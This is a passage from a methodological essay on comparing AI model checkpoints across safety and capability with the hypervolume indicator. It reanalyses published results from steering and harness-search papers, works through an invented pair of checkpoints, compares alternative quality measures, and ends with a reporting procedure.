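The mean inner product for CAGE hardly changes between the two lists (0.795 in the main results, about 0.815 in the others), so the missing ends are unlikely to explain why PARM's value fell from 2.75 to 0.502. The remaining explanations are differences in training, prompts and possibly the scale of the rewards, and the papers don't contain enough detail to choose between them.

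### A gain of 129% or 200%?

Chen and colleagues write that CAGE improves the hypervolume by more than 200% and the mean inner product by more than 150%, but their table shows smaller gains.

| Compared with | Ratio of hypervolumes | Gain in hypervolume | Gain in mean inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 2.29 | 129% | 55% |
| GenARM | 2.36 | 136% | 57% |
| PARM | 2.55 | 155% | 58% |

Both claims would be correct as ratios. CAGE's hypervolume is more than 200% *of* every older method's, and its mean inner product is more than 150% of theirs. The authors probably reported the ratio as the increase. They calculate the increase correctly for a larger base model, where CAGE's 356.32 is a 35.9% gain over GenARM's 262.23.

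A gain of 129% is still large, and if both methods were measured the same way, it's hard to attribute to sampling noise. But like UniARM's 18.5%, it doesn't measure how much better the replies are.

### The closest thing to comparing two models

All three groups also steered Alpaca-65B, a larger model from the same family, with reward models trained on the 7B version. These results are the closest the papers come to comparing checkpoints, because the steering method stays the same while the model being steered changes. None of the groups presents the results this way, but readers can make the comparison from their tables. The percentages below are the increase in hypervolume from replacing Alpaca-7B with Alpaca-65B.

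| Steering method | Lin and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 15.5% | 14.4% | 137% |
| PARM | 7.4% | 10.9% | 116% |
| UniARM | n/a | 2.1% | n/a |
| CAGE | n/a | n/a | 36% |

The first two groups' results again agree. In both, the larger model looks somewhat better, and its advantage shrinks as the steering method improves. In the third paper, the same change of model more than doubles the hypervolume with GenARM or PARM.

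One possible explanation is that Chen and colleagues used a different reference point or list of weights for the larger model. They say they kept the decoding settings the same, but that doesn't cover the reference point or the weights. A reader could quote published figures from 2% to 137% for how much better Alpaca-65B is on this task. All the figures show that it is better, which is probably all a reader can conclude from them.

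### A reversal in published scores

The papers plot their averaged frontiers without listing the coordinates, so readers can't recalculate the main hypervolumes from another reference point. But Xie and colleagues print the scores of individual replies for two example prompts. For one of these, an offensive question, they give PARM's and UniARM's scores at all eleven weight settings, so a reader can draw a small frontier for each method and calculate its hypervolume from two reference points.

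PARM's most useful configuration, with a weight of 0.3 on helpfulness, scores 16 on harmlessness and 2.09 on helpfulness. It dominates six of PARM's other ten configurations. UniARM has no configuration as strong in the middle of the range, but its best scores are higher on both harmlessness (19.00, against 16 for PARM) and helpfulness (8.00, against 7.68).

The first reference point below is the nadir point of the combined frontier. The second is a round number below every score in both examples. These totals come from applying the strip formula to the scores from Xie and colleagues, who don't report hypervolumes for single prompts.

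| Reference point (harmlessness, helpfulness) | PARM | UniARM | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−22.87, −5.18) | 312 | 269 | PARM, by 16% |
| (−50, −50) | 3,619 | 3,719 | UniARM, by 2.8% |

Moving the reference point reverses the order, as the linear rule predicts when one set is stronger at both ends and the other in the middle. Lowering both coordinates of the first reference point by about 13 produces a tie. Most of the change comes from the helpfulness coordinate, where each point of reduction adds 3 to UniARM's hypervolume relative to PARM's, compared with 0.32 for each point of reduction in harmlessness.

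This example shows that the reversals in the invented pair of checkpoints can also happen with scores that real reward models gave to real replies. It doesn't show that the main comparison between PARM and UniARM would reverse, because the main totals use averages over 1,500 prompts and this is one prompt, chosen in the paper as an illustration.

In the same example, PARM's harmlessness score rises from −2.4 to 12.31 and then drops to −7.65 as the weight on helpfulness falls from 0.7 to 0.6 to 0.5. Xie and colleagues use this to argue that PARM doesn't follow the user's weights reliably. Hypervolume doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on which weights produced which point. Shuffling the weights among PARM's eleven replies would leave the hypervolume unchanged.

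This may also explain why GenARM came second of four on hypervolume but last on the mean inner product in the first paper. A deployer who tests every setting and picks one needs only a good frontier, but if users can move a slider, the slider also has to work. The mean inner product is more relevant than hypervolume for judging that, although it depends on the reward scales.

### The same task with three objectives

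All three groups also ran a second test, the helpful-assistant task, which adds humour as a third objective. The published hypervolumes differ even more between papers on this task. For GenARM, Lin and colleagues report 44.38 and Chen and colleagues report 7.17. Both steered LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with reward models based on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLLaMA. Lin and colleagues used 36 weight settings and 1,000 test prompts, while Chen and colleagues used 31 weight settings and 200 prompts.

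A sixfold difference in volume can come from a smaller difference in each score. If every side of a box is 1.84 times as long, its volume is 6.2 times as large. A moderately closer reference point could therefore account for the whole gap, as could a change in the scale of one reward.

Xie and colleagues used the same task name for a test with different models (Tulu-2-13B, steered by reward models based on Tulu-2-7B) and replies of at most 128 tokens. PARM led GenARM by 22% in that test and by 85% in Lin and colleagues' version, so the size of its lead evidently depends on the models and the measurement.

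In the version by Chen and colleagues, CAGE leads GenARM by 7.26 to 7.17, or 1.3%. That gap is smaller than most of the differences between the first two papers' measurements of the same method on the safety task. With only 200 prompts and no uncertainty interval, it would be unwise to conclude anything from it.

Chen and colleagues' breakdown by pairs of objectives is much more informative than the total. CAGE has the larger area when the user cares only about helpfulness and humour (2.26 to GenARM's 1.60), but GenARM has the larger area when the user cares only about harmlessness and humour (1.81 to 1.53). These large, opposite differences aren't visible in the nearly tied totals, and the second would matter to a deployer who mainly wanted harmless replies.

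### A volume with a cost axis

In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) keep the models fixed and change the harness, the Python code that writes a model's prompts, routes its calls and reads its output. An AI agent proposes new harnesses, and the search favours those that are accurate and safe and use few tokens. The researchers found the harnesses with Claude Haiku 4.5 and then ran them on twelve models, including Haiku.

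The MoMHa paper measures hypervolume over accuracy, safety and token efficiency. MoMHa scores 0.481, the highest of 15 variants. MH, a similar search that optimises accuracy alone, scores 0.362. The main text doesn't give the reference point or the formula that converts token counts into efficiency, and refers readers to an appendix for the details.

If each harness is a single point at its average scores, a rough check shows that the published hypervolumes are too large for the obvious setup, in which each axis runs from 0 to 1 and the reference point is the origin. MoMHa's average accuracy on the seven capability tests is 0.539 and its average safety is 0.781, so even with perfect token efficiency its box would have a volume of only 0.42. The same calculation gives at most 0.27 for MH. Both volumes are well below the published totals.

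The extra volume could come from treating the twelve models as separate points, from rescaling the axes, or from a reference point below zero. The result means something different in each case. If the twelve models are the points, the frontier describes a choice between models, not between settings of one model.

Mukherjee and Tanjim also rank harnesses by a joint score, which they define as accuracy times safety divided by the natural logarithm of the token count. With MoMHa's averages, including 672 tokens per example, this formula gives about 0.07. The published score is 0.482, so they seem to have rescaled it without saying so.

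The choice of reference point also matters on the safety axis. The safety score is the average of the share of unsafe requests that the system refuses and the share of harmless requests that it helps with. A system that refuses everything or complies with everything scores 0.5, so the natural floor is 0.5 rather than zero. MoMHa's safety score (0.781) is 1.4 times MH's (0.569) when measured from zero, but about four times as large when measured from 0.5. With a reference point of zero, most of MH's credit for safety comes from the 0.5 that a system would score without distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones.

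Mukherjee and Tanjim also report that MH contributes no unique volume, which means that each combination of accuracy, safety and efficiency it achieves above the reference point is also achieved by at least one other variant. This is more useful to deployers than the gap of 0.119, because it tells them they can leave MH out without losing anything on these three measures. MoMHa alone may not cover everything MH does, since different variants could cover different parts. The result is not very surprising, because MH was set up to optimise only one of the three objectives.

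A single total also hides differences between the twelve models. By the joint score, MoMHa's harnesses are best for eight of them. GEPA does better for GPT-5.4, and DSPy is best for GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Mukherjee and Tanjim attribute the last three results to the models' long chains of reasoning, which raise the token count whatever the harness. The overall ranking would mislead someone deploying one of those models.

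The most relevant result for comparing checkpoints may be that average safety across the same twelve models rises from 0.569 with MH's harnesses to 0.781 with MoMHa's, with no change to any model's parameters. If a developer releases a new checkpoint together with a new harness, an evaluator who tests the old and new releases as shipped can't tell how much of any gain in hypervolume comes from the model. To separate the two effects, the evaluator would need to run both checkpoints with the same harness, and preferably with each of the two harnesses, because a harness that suits one model may not suit the next.

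## What should be reported alongside a hypervolume?

An evaluator who reports a hypervolume should also publish the scores of the individual configurations, the reference point and scales, the result of a dominance test, and the area each checkpoint reaches that the other doesn't. If neither checkpoint dominates, readers also need to know how the lead changes across reasonable reference points. For the invented pair, the evaluator would report that checkpoint 2 is better in the middle of the range and checkpoint 1 at both ends, instead of "checkpoint 1 leads by 0.011". Other measures can help decide which advantage matters more, but each involves its own arbitrary choice.

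### The area that each checkpoint reaches alone

The dominance test comes first because it needs no reference point. In the invented example, neither checkpoint dominates the other, so the next step is to split the difference between their hypervolumes into a gain and a loss.

This requires one extra calculation, the hypervolume of all six configurations pooled, which is 0.698 measured from the origin. Subtracting one checkpoint's hypervolume from this leaves the area that only the other checkpoint reaches, which is 0.051 for checkpoint 2 and 0.062 for checkpoint 1. The same subtraction works with three or more objectives.

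| Reference point | Only checkpoint 1 | Only checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.062 | 0.051 | +0.011 |
| (0, 0.25) | 0.042 | 0.051 | −0.009 |
| (0.10, 0.10) | 0.048 | 0.051 | −0.003 |
| (0.50, 0.40) | 0 | 0.051 | −0.051 |
| (0.70, 0) | 0.032 | 0.020 | +0.012 |
| (0.70, 0.30) | 0.008 | 0.020 | −0.012 |

Checkpoint 2's own area is 0.051 for every reference point up to the nadir point, (0.50, 0.40), because all of it lies above that point. Checkpoint 1's own area lies at the two ends of the range and shrinks from 0.062 to zero as the reference point moves up to the nadir point. An evaluator who used only the nadir point would therefore report a gain and no loss, even though checkpoint 2 no longer reaches a safety of 0.98 or a capability of 0.82.

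The published example that compares two extreme points with four inner ones behaves the same way. Li and colleagues shade the area exclusive to each set in their figure. When the reference point moves away, the inner set's exclusive area stays at 10 while the extreme set's grows from 2 to 12, and this growth accounts for the entire reversal.

For a series of checkpoints, the change in hypervolume from one release to the next equals the gain minus the loss. A trend line can therefore show the gain and the loss at every step, which takes only nine pairs of values for ten checkpoints.

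Measurement noise inflates both the gained area and the lost area. Suppose two identical checkpoints each have one configuration at (0.80, 0.60), and each measured safety score is independently 0.05 too high or too low. In one case out of four, the newer checkpoint scores 0.10 higher on safety and appears to gain an area of 0.06. The average gain is 0.015, and so is the average loss, even though the checkpoints are identical. The evaluator can estimate this background level by computing the gain and loss between two evaluations of the same checkpoint, and should report a confidence interval for each area.

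### A range of reference points

With two objectives, a small plot can show which checkpoint has the largest hypervolume at each plausible reference point. The axes are the reference point's safety and capability values, and the shading identifies the leading checkpoint.

Up to the nadir point, the map for the invented pair has a single boundary, the break-even line 0.06 × safety + 0.08 × capability = 0.011. Readers can insert their own minimums. With a minimum safety of 0.30, for instance, checkpoint 2 leads for any capability reference up to 0.40. Above the nadir point the boundary changes direction, and the simplest way to find it is to use a grid of reference points. With a safety reference of 0.70, checkpoint 1 leads if the capability reference is below 0.15.

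Averaging the lead over the whole range of reference points produces a form of weighted hypervolume, in which each requirement's weight is the share of reference points that lie below it on both scores. Between the origin and the nadir point, the average favours checkpoint 2 by 0.020, but an evaluator who reports only that number has chosen those weights by accident. With the map, the evaluator chooses only the range of reference points to show.

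### Hypervolume as the chance of meeting a requirement

Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca show that the reading of hypervolume as a share of requirements holds for any bounded region, not just the unit square, if every requirement in it is equally likely. For the box between the reference point and the ideal point, this formula gives the chance that some configuration meets a randomly drawn requirement:

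chance = hypervolume / [(ideal safety − reference safety) × (ideal capability − reference capability)].

The two checkpoints have a combined ideal point of (0.98, 0.82). The box from the origin to this point has an area of about 0.804, so checkpoint 1 meets 80.5% of requirements and checkpoint 2 meets 79.1%. When the box starts at the nadir point instead, checkpoint 1 meets 22% and checkpoint 2 meets 48%.

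Both checkpoints have to be measured against the same box. If checkpoint 2's box ended at its own ideal point, (0.90, 0.76), it would meet 93% of requirements with the reference point at the origin. It would seem to lead, but only because its box leaves out the hardest requirements. A shared ideal point moves when a later checkpoint sets a new high on either score, which changes the percentages but not the order of the checkpoints. For scores that can't exceed 1, using (1, 1) as the top corner avoids this problem.

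A requirement here applies to average scores, so a configuration with a safety score of 0.90 meets a requirement of 0.90 even though it fails on a tenth of harmful prompts. *Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies requirements to single outputs instead. If a share s of a model's outputs meets a requirement, the probability that at least one of n independent outputs meets it is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, which is 57% for a share of 10% and eight outputs. This probability is useful for a system that generates several candidates and keeps the best, but it doesn't measure how a configuration performs on average.

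The requirements reading also suggests putting the reference point at the lowest scores that any deployer would accept. Suppose nobody would deploy a model with a safety score below 0.70 or a capability score below 0.30. From (0.70, 0.30), checkpoint 1's hypervolume is 0.043 and checkpoint 2's is 0.055. In a box that extends to (1, 1), they meet 20% and 26% of requirements. If the evaluator dropped the capability minimum to zero, checkpoint 1 would have the larger hypervolume, 0.127 compared with 0.115. Evaluators therefore have to record the minimums before anyone sees the scores.

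Li and colleagues show how much such minimums can matter with the example of a software product that should be cheap, must support at least 1,500 simultaneous users, and gains nothing from supporting more than 3,000. Without these limits, design set B has a larger hypervolume than set A, 4,625,000 to 4,375,000. The researchers then discard a cheap design in set B that supports only 1,000 users and count another design's 4,000 users as 3,000. Set B's hypervolume falls to 3,375,000, while set A's doesn't change. Both hypervolumes still include the first 1,500 users, which every remaining design supports. When the reference point is moved up to 1,500 users, set A is still ahead, by 1,750,000 to 1,500,000.

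### Two thresholds for each score

A uniform draw treats every requirement above the minimums as equally likely, which is hard to believe. Emmerich, Deutz and Yevseyeva (2015), in *A Bayesian Approach to Portfolio Selection in Multicriteria Group Decision Making*, ask the decision-maker for two levels per objective instead. Below the lower level L, the decision-maker certainly rejects the option. Above the upper level U, further improvement makes no difference. For a score y between them, the probability of acceptance on that objective is

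((y − L)/(U − L))^k,

where the exponent k sets how quickly acceptance rises. The evaluator replaces every score with its acceptance probability and measures the hypervolume from (0, 0). If the decision-maker's thresholds for the two objectives are independent, the result is the probability that the set contains at least one acceptable option.

With levels of 0.70 and 0.95 for safety, 0.30 and 0.70 for capability, and k = 1, checkpoint 1's safest configuration becomes (1, 0.25) and its middle one becomes (0.40, 0.625). Its most capable configuration is too unsafe to count. Checkpoint 1's hypervolume is therefore 0.40 × 0.625 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.40. Checkpoint 2's safest and middle configurations become (0.80, 0.50) and (0.40, 0.875), which gives a hypervolume of 0.55. So checkpoint 1 has a 40% chance of offering an acceptable configuration, and checkpoint 2 has a 55% chance.

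Each of checkpoint 1's two usable configurations has an acceptance probability of 0.25. The same person judges both with the same thresholds, so the chances overlap, and the hypervolume includes the overlap only once. Treating the chances as independent would wrongly give a 44% probability that at least one configuration is accepted.

If several decision-makers must all agree, the evaluator multiplies their acceptance probabilities for each objective before measuring the hypervolume. With two independent reviewers who have the levels above, the chance that at least one configuration satisfies both falls to 11.5% for checkpoint 1 and 24% for checkpoint 2. These are relative drops of about 71% and 56%. Checkpoint 1 drops more because its safest configuration is barely capable enough for even one reviewer.

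*Integration of Preferences in Hypervolume-Based Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Wagner and Trautmann, 2010) had already combined acceptance curves of this kind with hypervolume and argued that they make the reference point intuitive to set. The curves do replace an abstract point with questions that a safety team can answer, but the exponent is harder to set because few people could say whether their own is 2 or 4. Raising the exponent for safety describes people who mostly insist on scores near the upper level, and the order of the pair reverses when that exponent passes a value slightly above 3.

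The measure treats all scores above the upper level as equal, so improving safety from 0.98 to 0.99 adds nothing, and the measure is only weakly Pareto compliant. It also assumes that the thresholds are independent, which may not be true. A hospital, for example, might demand both high safety and high capability. Emmerich and colleagues leave correlated preferences to future work.

### The same pair under other measures

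The evaluator could also use a measure without a low reference point. The table shows the main candidates' values for the pair. Lower values are better for the shortfall, utility loss, R2 and dominance move.

| Measure | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Better | What the evaluator has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shortfall (additive epsilon) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 2 | Scales |
| Utility at equal weights | 0.69 | 0.725 | 2 | Weights, scales |
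| Utility at 0.9 weight on safety | 0.922 | 0.860 | 1 | Weights, scales |
| Utility at 0.9 weight on capability | 0.788 | 0.744 | 1 | Weights, scales |
| Expected utility, all weights equally likely | 0.788 | 0.765 | 1 | Distribution of weights, scales |
| Largest utility loss | 0.049 | 0.080 | 1 | Range of weights, scales |
| Exact R2, ideal point (1, 1) | 0.148 | 0.154 | 1 | Ideal point, weights, scales |
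| Exact R2, ideal point (0.98, 0.82) | 0.095 | 0.085 | 2 | Ideal point, weights, scales |
| Dominance move | 0.30 | 0.14 | 2 | Scales |
| Best capability at a safety of at least 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 2 | Safety level |
| Best capability at a safety of at least 0.95 | 0.40 | none | 1 | Safety level |

Counting the rows would be meaningless, because a longer table could tip the count either way.

### The largest shortfall

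The additive epsilon indicator is the smallest amount that, added to every score of one checkpoint, would make it cover the other. For checkpoints A and B,

ε(A, B) = max over b in B of [min over a in A of max(b's safety − a's safety, b's capability − a's capability)].

To find checkpoint 2's shortfall, the evaluator finds its closest substitute for each of checkpoint 1's configurations and takes the largest gap. The closest substitute for (0.98, 0.40) is (0.90, 0.50), which falls short by 0.08 in safety. The closest substitute for (0.50, 0.82) is (0.60, 0.76), which falls short by 0.06 in capability. Checkpoint 2 already covers (0.80, 0.55), so its overall shortfall is the larger of the two gaps, 0.08. Checkpoint 1 falls short by 0.10 for every one of checkpoint 2's configurations.

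This number is useful to someone deciding whether to upgrade, because whichever configuration of checkpoint 1 they use now, checkpoint 2 has one that is at most 0.08 worse on either score. It also serves as a dominance test, since a shortfall of zero or less means that one checkpoint covers the other. Hayes and colleagues prefer it to hypervolume partly because it can bound how much a user might lose.

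But it gives the same weight to 0.08 of safety as to 0.08 of capability, even though going from 0.98 to 0.90 in safety means five times as many violations. On the logarithmic safety scale, checkpoint 2's shortfall is 0.70 and checkpoint 1's is still 0.10, so their order reverses.

The indicator also depends on only one score of one configuration, so Checkpoint 2's best capability could fall from 0.76 to 0.74 without changing either shortfall. Li and Yao give a more extreme example with ten objectives, where lower scores are better. One solution scores 0 on nine objectives and 1 on the last, and the other scores 1 on those nine and 0 on the last. Each falls short of the other by 1, although most people would choose the first.

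Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning*, found the indicator too pessimistic for this reason. They searched for policies that trade infections against social restrictions, and reported the mean shortfall, the largest shortfall and the hypervolume. Averaged over the five configurations on the two checkpoints' combined frontier, the shortfall is 0.06 for checkpoint 1 and 0.028 for checkpoint 2. Reymond and colleagues had to build their comparison frontier from the results of all their runs, so adding a better method would change their figures, a problem that doesn't arise when two checkpoints are compared directly.

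### Expected utility

Expected utility starts from users. In the version that Felten, Gareev and colleagues (2023) use in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, each user has a weight w for safety and picks the configuration with the highest value of

w × safety + (1 − w) × capability.

The measure averages these highest values over all users. A user who weights safety and capability equally gets 0.69 from checkpoint 1, using its safest configuration, and 0.725 from checkpoint 2, using its middle one. Checkpoint 2 is better for safety weights between about 0.36 and 0.58, and checkpoint 1 is better for all others. Checkpoint 1 has the higher average if every weight is equally likely, but checkpoint 2 has the higher average, 0.725 to 0.700, if weights lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

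The formula has no reference point, as Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) note in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Adding a constant to every capability score raises both checkpoints' utilities equally. But the comparison now depends on the distribution of weights instead, and a uniform distribution is no better justified than the origin was as a reference point. Hayes and colleagues accept that the measure needs a good prior, meaning a realistic description of what users want. A developer with records of which settings its customers choose might have one, but an outside evaluator usually won't.

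Hayes and colleagues support their preference with an example of an algorithm learning to control a dam. At one step of training, expected utility almost doubled while hypervolume rose by 30%. They conclude that hypervolume doesn't reflect the user's utility. The percentages are weak evidence, because the 30% depends on the reference point (the worst result found in training) and the doubling depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Their other objection is stronger. A unit of hypervolume doesn't correspond to anything a user would recognise as value, unless the evaluator adopts something like the requirements reading.

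The straight-line formula also leaves out some configurations. Checkpoint 1's middle configuration lies just inside the convex hull, so no weight makes it the best choice. Its capability could rise from 0.55 to 0.557 without changing expected utility, but that improvement would benefit someone who must have a safety of 0.80 and can't mix configurations at random.

Bonin and colleagues also report the share of weights at which a new set of results gives more than 10% less utility than a baseline. In their experiments, a technique for reusing training data made simulated robots perform worse in 19 of 36 settings, and this share tracked the damage more closely (a correlation of −0.73) than a count of the distinct trade-offs did (0.40). Some of that correlation is expected, since they calculate the share and the utility from the same results. For the invented pair, neither checkpoint is more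 than 10% worse than the other at any weight. With a limit of 5%, checkpoint 2 is worse at 34% of weights and checkpoint 1 at 6%. These percentages also depend on where each scale has its zero, which acts somewhat like a reference point.

Hayes and colleagues also describe a worst-case version, the most utility that any user loses by having one checkpoint instead of the best available. For linear utilities, checkpoint 1's largest loss is 0.049 and checkpoint 2's is 0.080. The epsilon indicator ranks the two checkpoints in the opposite order, although it is also a worst-case measure. A user in the middle of the range can partly make up for checkpoint 1's weakness there by switching to its very safe configuration, but the epsilon indicator doesn't count the extra safety.

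### R2, dominance move and a fixed safety level

Exact R2 measures from a high point instead of a low one, so the evaluator has to choose an ideal point. This choice can reverse a ranking, just as the choice of reference point can for hypervolume. Checkpoint 1 is slightly better when the ideal point is (1, 1), but checkpoint 2 is better when it is set to the best scores observed, (0.98, 0.82).

Li and Yao's dominance move is the smallest total improvement that would make one set cover another. Unlike the epsilon indicator, it counts every gap. Checkpoint 2 needs 0.08 more safety in its safest configuration and 0.06 more capability in its most capable one, a total of 0.14. Checkpoint 1 needs 0.10 in each of its three configurations, a total of 0.30. The measure adds safety and capability together, so it depends on their scales, even though Li and Yao describe it as free of parameters. On the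 logarithmic safety scale, checkpoint 2 needs 0.76 and checkpoint 1 about 0.30. Testing more settings of one checkpoint can increase the other checkpoint's dominance move but can't reduce it.

Capability at a fixed safety level is the easiest measure to explain, and the right one if a law or a contract sets the level. Li and colleagues recommend the same approach whenever a hard requirement leaves only one objective to compare. Its weakness is that a checkpoint's capability can jump when the required safety passes the level of a tested configuration. At a required safety of 0.50, checkpoint 1 has the better capability, 0.82 to 0.76, but at 0.51 its capability drops to 0.55 while checkpoint 2 stays at 0.76. Reporting capability at several safety levels helps, and enough levels will describe the frontier.

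### Why keep the hypervolume?

Hypervolume increases with every improvement that extends the dominated region above the reference point. The epsilon indicator does not reflect the change in checkpoint 2's best capability, and expected utility does not reflect the change in checkpoint 1's middle configuration. Hypervolume is also more manageable for a long series, since ten checkpoints need ten hypervolumes but 90 pairwise shortfalls.

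Li and colleagues reviewed 95 studies in software engineering and call hypervolume generally the first choice among measures of overall quality, particularly for people who want balanced trade-offs. Hayes and colleagues recommend utility-based measures instead. The two recommendations differ less than they seem to, because hypervolume is itself an R2-type average over imagined users. An evaluator who knows the real users should model them. Otherwise, both approaches require inventing a population of users, and the requirements reading at least makes that population easy to describe.

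Felten and colleagues object that a single well-placed configuration can have a larger hypervolume than a frontier with many. With the reference point at the origin, a checkpoint with one configuration at (0.81, 0.81) would have a hypervolume of 0.656, larger than that of either checkpoint in the pair. It would also meet more requirements than either, but a deployer who needs a safety of 0.90 couldn't use it. Readers can't see this from the hypervolume alone, so a report has to list the configurations beside it.

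Adding more overall measures isn't a substitute. Li and colleagues point out that R2 and the epsilon indicator often rank sets much as hypervolume does, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems. They suggest combining measures with different preferences and plotting the points.

### A reporting procedure

The steps below need no model runs beyond the evaluation itself.

1. Before testing, record the tests, the scales, the number of settings per checkpoint and the rule for choosing them. Ask the people responsible for deployment for their minimum acceptable scores, and use these as the reference point. If they disagree, record the range.
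2. After testing, set aside trivial configurations, such as one that refuses everything. It adds no hypervolume from the origin, but it would raise checkpoint 2's utility at a 0.9 weight on safety from 0.86 to 0.90.
3. Compare the configurations directly and state whether either checkpoint dominates.
4. Report both hypervolumes, the area that each checkpoint reaches alone, and confidence intervals for all four. With minimums of (0.70, 0.30), the figures for checkpoints 1 and 2 are 0.043 and 0.055, with exclusive areas of 0.008 and 0.020.
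5. Map the leader over the recorded range of reference points, and repeat the map on a second safety scale if there is a case for one.
6. Add one measure that fits the decision. The largest shortfall suits existing users who are considering an upgrade, capability at a fixed level suits a legal requirement, and expected utility suits a developer who knows how its users choose.
7. Publish every configuration's scores, including the dominated ones, so that readers with other minimums can recalculate the result.
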